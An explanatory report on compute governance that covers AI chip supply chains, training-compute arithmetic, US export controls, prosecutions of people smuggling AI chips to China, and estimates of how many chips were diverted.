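# Can governments enforce limits on AI computing power? Chips, training runs, and the courts, companies, workers and campaigners who affect enforcement

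## What compute governance is and what enforcing it requires

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the computing power, or compute, that developers need to build and run it. Compute comes from AI chips, specialized processors that companies install by the thousand in data centers. The United States has restricted exports of the strongest AI chips since 2022. Some laws now impose duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute, and researchers have proposed international agreements that would ban the largest projects. To enforce any of these rules, someone must be able to establish where the chips are and what they are computing, and someone with authority must act on violations.

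*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for compute governance. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone who obtains a copy can make another at almost no cost. Governments have a poor record of preventing this; in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and a large cluster of them fills an industrial building and draws tens of megawatts, so outsiders can detect it. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, an auditor can count chips and look up their speed, and very few firms make them.

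Most product regulation takes effect only after a harmful use. Sastry and colleagues doubt this would be enough for the most capable models, because running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, and copies can spread widely through theft or open publication. A project is largest and hardest to hide during training.

They concede that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that some specialized models could be dangerous with little of it. They also concede that monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, that developers might learn to spread training over many sites, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The last of these is probably the most serious problem for enforcement. Under a fixed limit, developers can train more capable models each year, and a government that lowers the limit to keep up has to watch more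 sites, including smaller ones.

### Who makes the chips

ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, with Google, AMD and Amazon behind it.

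Epoch AI estimates that those four designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. An inspector trying to count AI chips at the source would therefore see mostly parts destined for AI chips on the lines that make high-bandwidth memory or do advanced packaging, but mostly silicon for other products on TSMC's processor lines.

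China is the main exception to this concentration, because Huawei designs its own AI chips. The supply of these chips is smaller, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The supply also depended partly on TSMC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, Huawei got TSMC to make its chips by ordering through other design firms, which shows that a bottleneck in the supply chain helps a government only if the company there knows who the customer is.

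### How much training a cluster can do

A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. In a training run, a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The size of the run is the total FLOP it uses. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the usual point of comparison is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

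US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a set of AI forecasts. Dividing by 16 bits gives a little under 1,000 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

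Real stocks of chips include different models, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100s. The conversion relies on the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

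Now take a cluster of 10,000 H100s. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose they achieve 40% of their rated speed:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 29 days, and a run of 10^26 takes about 290. The longer run is close to a practical ceiling, because Epoch AI finds economic reasons to keep training runs under about nine months. Finishing a 10^26 run in 90 days would require about 32,000 H100s.

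A patient developer could also reach 10^25 FLOP with 1,000 H100s in the same 290 days. A rule that counts total FLOP treats the two projects alike, but the smaller one needs only a tenth of the building space and electrical power, so an inspector has much less to find.

10,000 chips is no longer a large number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts total sales up to then at roughly 20 million. The example cluster is 0.05% of that total. If a control system lost track of that share of the world's AI chips, and they ended up in one place, their owner could complete a 10^25 run in a month.

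### Owning, renting and training

Governments can restrict who may own AI chips, who may rent them, and how large a training run may be.

Rules on chip ownership are the oldest form of compute governance. Export controls require a license before a chip goes to a listed country or company, and officials check shipments, sales papers and buyers. The United States writes the most important export controls, but other governments have their own. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for US AI chips leaving or crossing its territory, as The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reported.

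A company that rents chips sends its work over a network to a data center that someone else owns, perhaps in another country, and no hardware crosses a border. Much of the industry works this way; OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Renting also left a wide gap in US policy. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), they could apparently rent time on them in Southeast Asia until a US rule of November 2026 addressed the practice.

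A limit on the size of a training run applies no matter who owns the chips. Existing legal thresholds mostly trigger duties, while several proposed agreements would ban runs outright above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This limit is also the hardest of the three to check, because officials need to know what the chips are computing, and a data center's location and size reveal very little about that. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. From outside, a month of small, lawful runs there might look much like a month spent on one large, forbidden run.

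### Four tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the technical work of enforcing an international AI agreement into three tasks: keeping new chips inside the controlled system, checking what known chips do, and finding hidden ones. These tasks also fit national rules reasonably well. The paper does not cover a fourth task, responding to violations, or the legal and commercial obstacles through which companies, courts, workers and campaigners affect enforcement.

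**Keeping new chips inside the system.** The goal is for every new chip in scope to end up in a monitored facility. Someone has to track each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation, refuse transfers to outsiders, and halt any factory inspectors cannot track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because there are so few factories.

Companies have the most influence here, since they design the product and know the buyer. After the first US controls, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to meet the legal limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. Under US law, a seller's liability depends on what it knew about the end use, according to the Congressional Research Service. This gives firms some reason not to ask. Companies also face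 pressure from other governments. China's 2020 antitrust terms require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

Companies and campaigners both try to change the rule itself. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort that kept the Gain AI Act out of the annual defense law, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill would have given US buyers first claim on AI chips. Advocacy groups press the same legislators for tighter controls. Courts could become involved through disputes over the terms of a license. In August 2025, the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Constitution forbids export taxes and a statute forbids charging for export licenses, so a judge might have to decide whether either prohibition applies to that arrangement.

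**Checking what known chips do.** Koopmanschap and Barten describe a strict regime in which inspectors have continuous access to each site, tamper-proof cameras and meters record activity, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubt remains, the inspectors switch the chips off. The researchers consider this sufficient, largely because someone in a data center can always cut the power.

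That confidence depends on an inspector being present. Under US export controls, officials have had difficulty even visiting licensed buyers in China, so present practice is far from the regime in the paper. The operator of a data center holds most of the records an inspector would want, and it could ask a court to protect its customers' privacy or its own trade secrets. The operator's engineers know which jobs they are running and can refuse to run them. Sastry and colleagues cite the protest by Google employees that led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military contract.

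**Finding hidden chips** is the task that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first. As the compute needed for a violation falls, the facility needed to house it shrinks until it looks like any other commercial building. They put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the cluster in the example above. The better new chips are tracked, the less inspectors have to search. If no new chip escapes tracking, they have to find the old stock only once, when the agreement begins.

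Much of the evidence would come from people and paperwork. Companies hold sales records. Building permits are often public, so residents who contest a data center may bring out details its owner wanted to keep private. Employees can report an undeclared site, but inspectors most need such reports about small facilities, which employ few people who could make them.

**Responding to a violation.** Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, and say that they do not specify what should follow or what response would deter the next violator. This is a large omission, because a developer who expects to be caught may still go ahead if the penalty is small or slow enough.

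Two settlements with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, give an idea of the size of penalties. Both appear in BIS's *News and Updates*, and neither involved AI chips. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, shipped about $126 million of machines to a blacklisted Chinese company in 2021 and 2022 without a license. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows. Bosch supplied Huawei and its affiliates with about $72 million of sensors and software between 2020 and 2024, reported itself, and in June 2026 agreed to pay $36 million, half the value. The circumstances differed, but BIS presented the Bosch case as an example of the benefits of coming forward. Relative to sales, Bosch's penalty was a quarter of Applied Materials', which strongly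 suggests to other companies that reporting themselves can reduce what they pay.

Enforcement is weaker on speed. Applied Materials settled more than three years after its last illegal shipment. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which compounds to more than a hundredfold over three years. A fine that comes this late punishes the seller but does nothing about models the buyer has already trained.

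Courts matter more to this task than to the others, because prosecutors need convictions and companies can challenge an agency's orders. Workers may supply the evidence. Campaigners can press an agency that is slow to act, or go to court themselves. An agreement between states has no obvious equivalent for these roles, so its drafters would have to create them.

### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

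Whether a shipment was legal depends a good deal on its date. The United States imposed its first sweeping restrictions on advanced chips for China in October 2022, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. A year later it tightened the limits to catch chips designed to fall just below them, and extended the controls to countries in the Middle East and to overseas companies headquartered in China. In 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license requirement. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not be enforced. The administration first required a license for Nvidia's H20 and then, in August 2025, approved its sale to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump said that the more powerful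 H200 could go to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications for such chips case by case. In July BIS allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a license. On November 16, 2026 it released the rule on rented computing, which also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and added license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

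## Smuggled chips and front companies: the prosecutions

For most of the period since 2022, a US seller needed a license to ship an H100 to China but could ship the same chip to Malaysia or Singapore without one. A smuggler therefore had to persuade the seller that the chips would stay in a permitted country, and then send them to China. The seller relied mainly on paperwork in which the buyer named an end user (the organization that would run the chips) and stated what they would be used for. American and Taiwanese prosecutors have described several schemes that depended on such statements being false. The schemes differ mostly in who checked the statements and when.

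### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation run from Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty two months earlier. They admitted to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, reported that the US attorney described Hsu's conviction as the first for diverting AI chips.

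Hao Global, a shell company with almost no assets, received more than $50 million by wire from China. Hsu used money from China to order chips from a supplier in North Carolina, then falsified the shipping papers and routed the goods through Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips, less than a third of the headline amount, reached China, according to Covering Katy, a local news site.

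Prosecutors also charged two men they accuse of working with a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly obtained chips through straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else. Workers at US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and the export forms described the chips as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. Both men pleaded not guilty, and in March 2026 they were facing a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China. The court had set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026, with a maximum of ten years.

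The network's suppliers did not stop it, but investigators intercepted its goods in transit. Officers seized a misdescribed shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, according to court papers that CyberScoop obtained. The network kept buying for another three months, until an undercover agent entered the case on May 12 and law enforcement made a $30 million seizure the next day. Yuan allegedly helped work out a false story to get detained goods released, so the group seems to have thought it could recover from a seizure.

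Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the fullest study of chip smuggling so far, counts 1,776 H100s from Hao Global that reached China. If one buyer had collected them all, the chips could have finished a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 163 days at the 40% utilization assumed earlier.

Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that, on the day of the announcement, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, one of the two chip models in the case. The change did not make Hsu's exports lawful, because he had no license, but it does make it harder for prosecutors to argue that an H200 in China is a grave danger in itself.

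### Super Micro and the dummy servers

Super Micro Computer, a California company, builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor they call a fixer. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers for customers in China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors call it only "Company-1". Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a Bangkok firm that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand.

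Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to OBON through its own site in Taiwan. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything OBON bought. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of the servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and that most of the rest also ended up there.

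Super Micro had a compliance team to catch this kind of scheme, but one of the people allegedly giving it false documents sat on the company's board. In August 2025 the company audited the warehouse where OBON was supposed to be storing its purchases. The defendants had allegedly filled it with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. When a US Commerce Department inspection followed, Sun and a broker allegedly reused some of the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and attaching the stickers to the replicas. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, Sun lied to the Commerce officer.

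Even a perfect inspection in August or December would have been months too late to stop the $510 million of servers that left in the spring. An earlier check on electricity might have worked better. Officials say that OBON did not have the roughly 100 megawatts of data center space its purchases required, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation. Epoch AI estimates the order at about 80,000 chips, so 100 megawatts works out to about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which is plausible once cooling and the rest of the server are included. Anyone with the sales records could have done this calculation from a desk.

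Nvidia rejects the criticism. It told Bloomberg that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is no red flag, and that servers help such firms raise money for data center space. This is a fair answer for one order, because a new company may well buy servers before it has a data center, but it is much less convincing for deliveries spread over two years.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that Liaw pleaded not guilty in April. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027.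 Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme.

### An email to a Malaysian official

Federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, on October 1, 2026. They accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). An FBI official said he had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. The alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024. According to the indictment, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*).

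In one order from the alleged scheme, Lui bought 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million, and a packing list recorded their shipment to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an associate allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If so, the official had written notice of the diversion well before the American arrest. But Malaysia did not require permits for such exports until July 2025, so the official may have had no rule to enforce.

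NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reported that prosecutors asked the court to hold Lui without bail. The three charges against him remain allegations: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money.

### The Taiwanese charges

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, charged nine people in connection with 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than the H100. The case best shows how a manufacturer's own checks work, because prosecutors described how the group allegedly got around each one. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* summarizes their account.

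Nvidia sells such servers only to buyers on an approved list, who must declare the end user and promise not to resell. An order of eight or more also requires a site visit. According to prosecutors, a Super Micro employee told the group what the reviewers would ask for, so that it could prepare the documents. A distributor advanced the purchase money to avoid questions about its source, and others made the servers appear to be running in a Taiwanese data center. An Nvidia manager surnamed Chang allegedly concealed that the buyer lacked funds and that a mainland Chinese company was paying.

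Super Micro delivered the servers in three batches in January and March 2026. All 66 in the first two batches reached China, 16 directly and 50 through Indonesia. Of the 64 in the third batch, eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, and Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56 on their way to Japan.

After paying for the 74 servers that got through, the group made $21.2 million on them, or about $287,000 each. GZERO Media values those servers at roughly $40 million, which implies a profit margin of about 50%. At the same price, the 56 seized servers would have cost around $30 million. If the group had already paid for them, it lost all its earnings in one customs seizure. The two Super Micro employees allegedly received sales bonuses of only about $63,000 and $84,000.

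Prosecutors are asking for sentences of 18 months to five years, with the maximum for Chang. One alleged organizer is a fugitive. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* suggests this may be the first known case of an Nvidia employee facing legal action over chip smuggling. Taiwan has not accused Nvidia or Super Micro of wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* explains that breaking US export controls is not a crime in Taiwan, so the charges are for forgery, breach of trust and embezzlement. The prosecutors had a case only because the group allegedly deceived the sellers. If Nvidia and Super Micro had knowingly approved the sale, it is unclear which law would have applied.

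### Orders that a seller refused

Sellers' checks sometimes work. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three men who allegedly tried to buy servers through sham customers in Thailand. In October 2023 they placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which would have needed a license for China. A company's compliance staff blocked it. The group then tried to order 500 more, but that deal also failed. Five months after the first order, one of them allegedly drafted a pitch for new partners, and another told him to delete every mention of China. Authorities took all three into custody in March 2026, more than two years after the first refusal. A refusal protects the seller and keeps those chips out of China, but the buyer can still try elsewhere.

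Gerut also covers a Florida case in which prosecutors say a fake real-estate company in Tampa sent 400 A100s, the model before the H100, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The charges carry up to 20 years in prison for each export violation, but actual sentences may be far lower. Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally.

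### Sophgo's orders at TSMC

Huawei used the same deception one stage earlier, at the factory. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In 2023 and 2024 it made dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a processor's circuits, for a Chinese design company called Sophgo. The dies turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip, although US rules barred TSMC from making them for Huawei. In a letter, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called Sophgo a front company and said that Huawei obtained millions of dies this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

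A foundry has more trouble vetting an order than a company selling finished Nvidia servers does. An H100's capabilities are public, so the seller only has to check where it is going. A foundry works from its customer's design and depends on the customer to explain both what the chip is and who will use it. Sophgo's case shows that a customer could misstate either.

In January 2025 the Biden administration responded with the foundry due diligence rule. A foundry or packaging company that exports a chip made with 16- or 14-nanometer technology or finer must now presume that the chip is a controlled AI processor and needs a license, wherever it is going. The company can ship without a license only if an exemption applies, so a customer's description of the chip is no longer enough.

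In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide license requirement of January 2025. Moolenaar argues in his letter that this left it unclear whether TSMC could export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the new checks. He asked BIS either to confirm that the foundry requirement still applied or to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule and restate the requirement. BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. According to the letter, foundries had generally kept complying in the meantime, but for over a year a central control depended partly on their caution.

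### Who checks the buyers

Most of the people who check where AI chips go work for companies that profit from selling them. Their pay gives them a reason to approve doubtful buyers, as the Taiwanese bonuses illustrate. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave site visits to local salespeople. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

In early 2026 BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad, according to a member of Congress at a hearing covered in Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. These officers carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. They cover all controlled goods, not just AI chips. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, confirmed at the hearing that chips were being smuggled. Asked about checks in China, he said he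 had not seen evidence of long delays, but agreed that waiting a year for one would be unreasonable.

BIS had about $191 million in funding in fiscal year 2025. The servers in the Super Micro case alone cost 13 times as much. Congress has since approved an extra $44 million for work against illegal technology exports, including provision for new officers in Taiwan and Finland. Taiwan is an obvious place for an officer because servers in two of the cases above passed through it. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which Gerut reports would double the export control workforce.

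BIS will need the staff to judge the many additional buyers covered by the license requirements it added in November 2026. The requirements apply to the main transit countries in these cases, though not Japan, which the Taiwanese group allegedly used. They exempt US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. BIS can now examine a buyer before the chips leave, which is an improvement on visiting a warehouse months later, but a false end-user statement may fool a licensing officer as easily as it fooled a sales department.

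Penalties have risen faster than staff. BIS collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal 2025, more than its funding. According to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that penalties in export cases had risen eighteenfold over the Biden administration, and that they had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations.

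The two sets of numbers mostly cover different offenders. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026 for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. More than 80% of that came from two cases, the Applied Materials settlement and the $95 million Cadence paid over chip-design technology that went to a Chinese university. Neither involved smuggled AI chips. Large firms can pay and have reputations to protect, while a shell company like Hao Global has little the government can collect.

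For traders of that kind, the chance of losing the cargo probably matters more than a fine. If the goods sell for 50% more than they cost, a smuggler who risks only the goods breaks even when authorities seize a third of them. If they sell for twice their cost, which Epoch AI treats as the top of the usual range, the smuggler breaks even when authorities seize half. The risk of prison changes this calculation, but only for people whom a court with jurisdiction can reach. Peters told Congress that penalties might start at four times the value of the illegal transaction, twice the current maximum, though he warned against discouraging companies from reporting themselves.

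### How many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate of how many chips were smuggled. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implied roughly 100,000 H100s for sale at the end of 2024. The researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. They combined the data with press reports and multiplied the likely number of vendors by the likely sales of each. This gave an estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000.

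The trade then seems to have grown. The Financial Times reported that $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025, after the United States restricted the H20. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the newest full estimate. On the export side, it adds up chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts these for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, then scales the result up for undiscovered cases, which gives a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of vendors by their average sales, as CNAS did, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives a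 median of 700,000. Averaging the two simulations produces 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

| Estimate | Period | Method | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Number of vendors times sales per vendor | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | CNAS figure carried forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
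| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | Known diversions scaled up, blended with vendor sales | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS, so an error in the early guesses about vendors would affect all three. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs to require sellers to know their customers, partly because it cannot otherwise learn how buyers get around the controls.

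Customs data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents passing through Malaysia alone. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, and Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. Still, the gap makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

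Counts based only on documents are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that moved through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it included only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

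Nvidia argues that smuggling is a losing proposition because it does not service or support diverted systems. Buyers in China have still paid one and a half to two times the original price, so the lack of support evidently does not deter them. Even Epoch AI's lower bound for smuggled computing power, equivalent to 290,000 H100s, would fill 29 clusters of 10,000 H100s, each able to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in a month.

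None of these estimates includes the dies TSMC made for Sophgo. If each die had a third of an H100's computing power, two million of them would match Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips. The comparison is rough because the dies still needed memory and packaging before use, but one front company's foundry orders may have added as much to China's computing power as all the smuggling combined.

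### Why prosecutions do not reveal the share caught

Court cases reveal some of the smuggled chips but not the total, so they can't establish what share the authorities catch. If reliable cases add up to 150,000 H100-equivalents, and investigators and journalists find 80% of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they find 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers that whole range of detection rates plausible, with a median of 25%. It based the median partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no one has measured the rate for chips.

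Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversions. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, is under investigation but has not been charged. Before these two cases came to light, the same method would have produced a far smaller total. Another scheme of that size could be running now, or there may be none left. Big schemes leave more records and involve more people who might talk, so the detection rate for large orders is weak evidence of how often small dealers are caught, and journalists have found hundreds of those in China.

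Chips counted as "caught" may have been stopped before delivery or only traced afterwards. Investigators who arrest a repeat smuggler can often reconstruct earlier deliveries from bank records and messages, and those chips then count as detected although they are still in China. In the Taiwanese case, officers stopped 43% of the servers, whereas Lui's alleged shipments had ended long before his arrest. A rule meant to limit what a buyer can train succeeds only with chips that are stopped before they arrive.

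A rise in the number of defendants is hard to interpret for similar reasons. It could reflect more smuggling, more agents investigating it, or older inquiries coming to an end. A defense lawyer told Gerut that most investigations take years. Charges brought in 2026 therefore mostly concern trade from 2023 to 2025. Prosecutors also choose cases they can win, so they tend to pursue schemes with a defendant in the United States and a seller willing to share its files.

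Tax agencies deal with this problem by auditing a random sample of returns, including those that look honest. BIS could likewise pick declared buyers at random, visit their data centers on short notice, and have the servers run a test that a replica would fail. It could then use the share of missing chips to estimate the rate of diversion among declared sales. With 11 officers abroad, BIS could hardly spare any to visit buyers it had no reason to suspect. The Chip Security Act, discussed below, would have the chips supply some of this information.

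## Nvidia, Megaspeed and the licenses to sell to China

BIS has so few inspectors abroad that it depends on chip sellers, especially Nvidia, to notice suspicious buyers. Nvidia can refuse a customer without publishing a reason or proving anything in court. But it loses revenue whenever it does, and it lobbies the officials who write the rules. Its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company, and its campaign to sell the H200 in China showed both its ability to block sales and its interest in making them.

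### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Megaspeed served Chinese customers, including Alibaba, from data centers outside China, which was not in itself illegal. US investigators suspected that some of the chips were going to China. Megaspeed denies this, and prosecutors have not charged it.

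In mid-November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments published their own chronology, which MeriTalk summarized. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, US agents and Singaporean officials carried out a check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, 17 months after Nvidia's ban.

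Nvidia therefore acted much sooner than the government did. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, imposed the ban after the company ran into obstacles inspecting some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia can stop shipping on its own, whereas a US official whom a foreign company turns away needs help from the local police.

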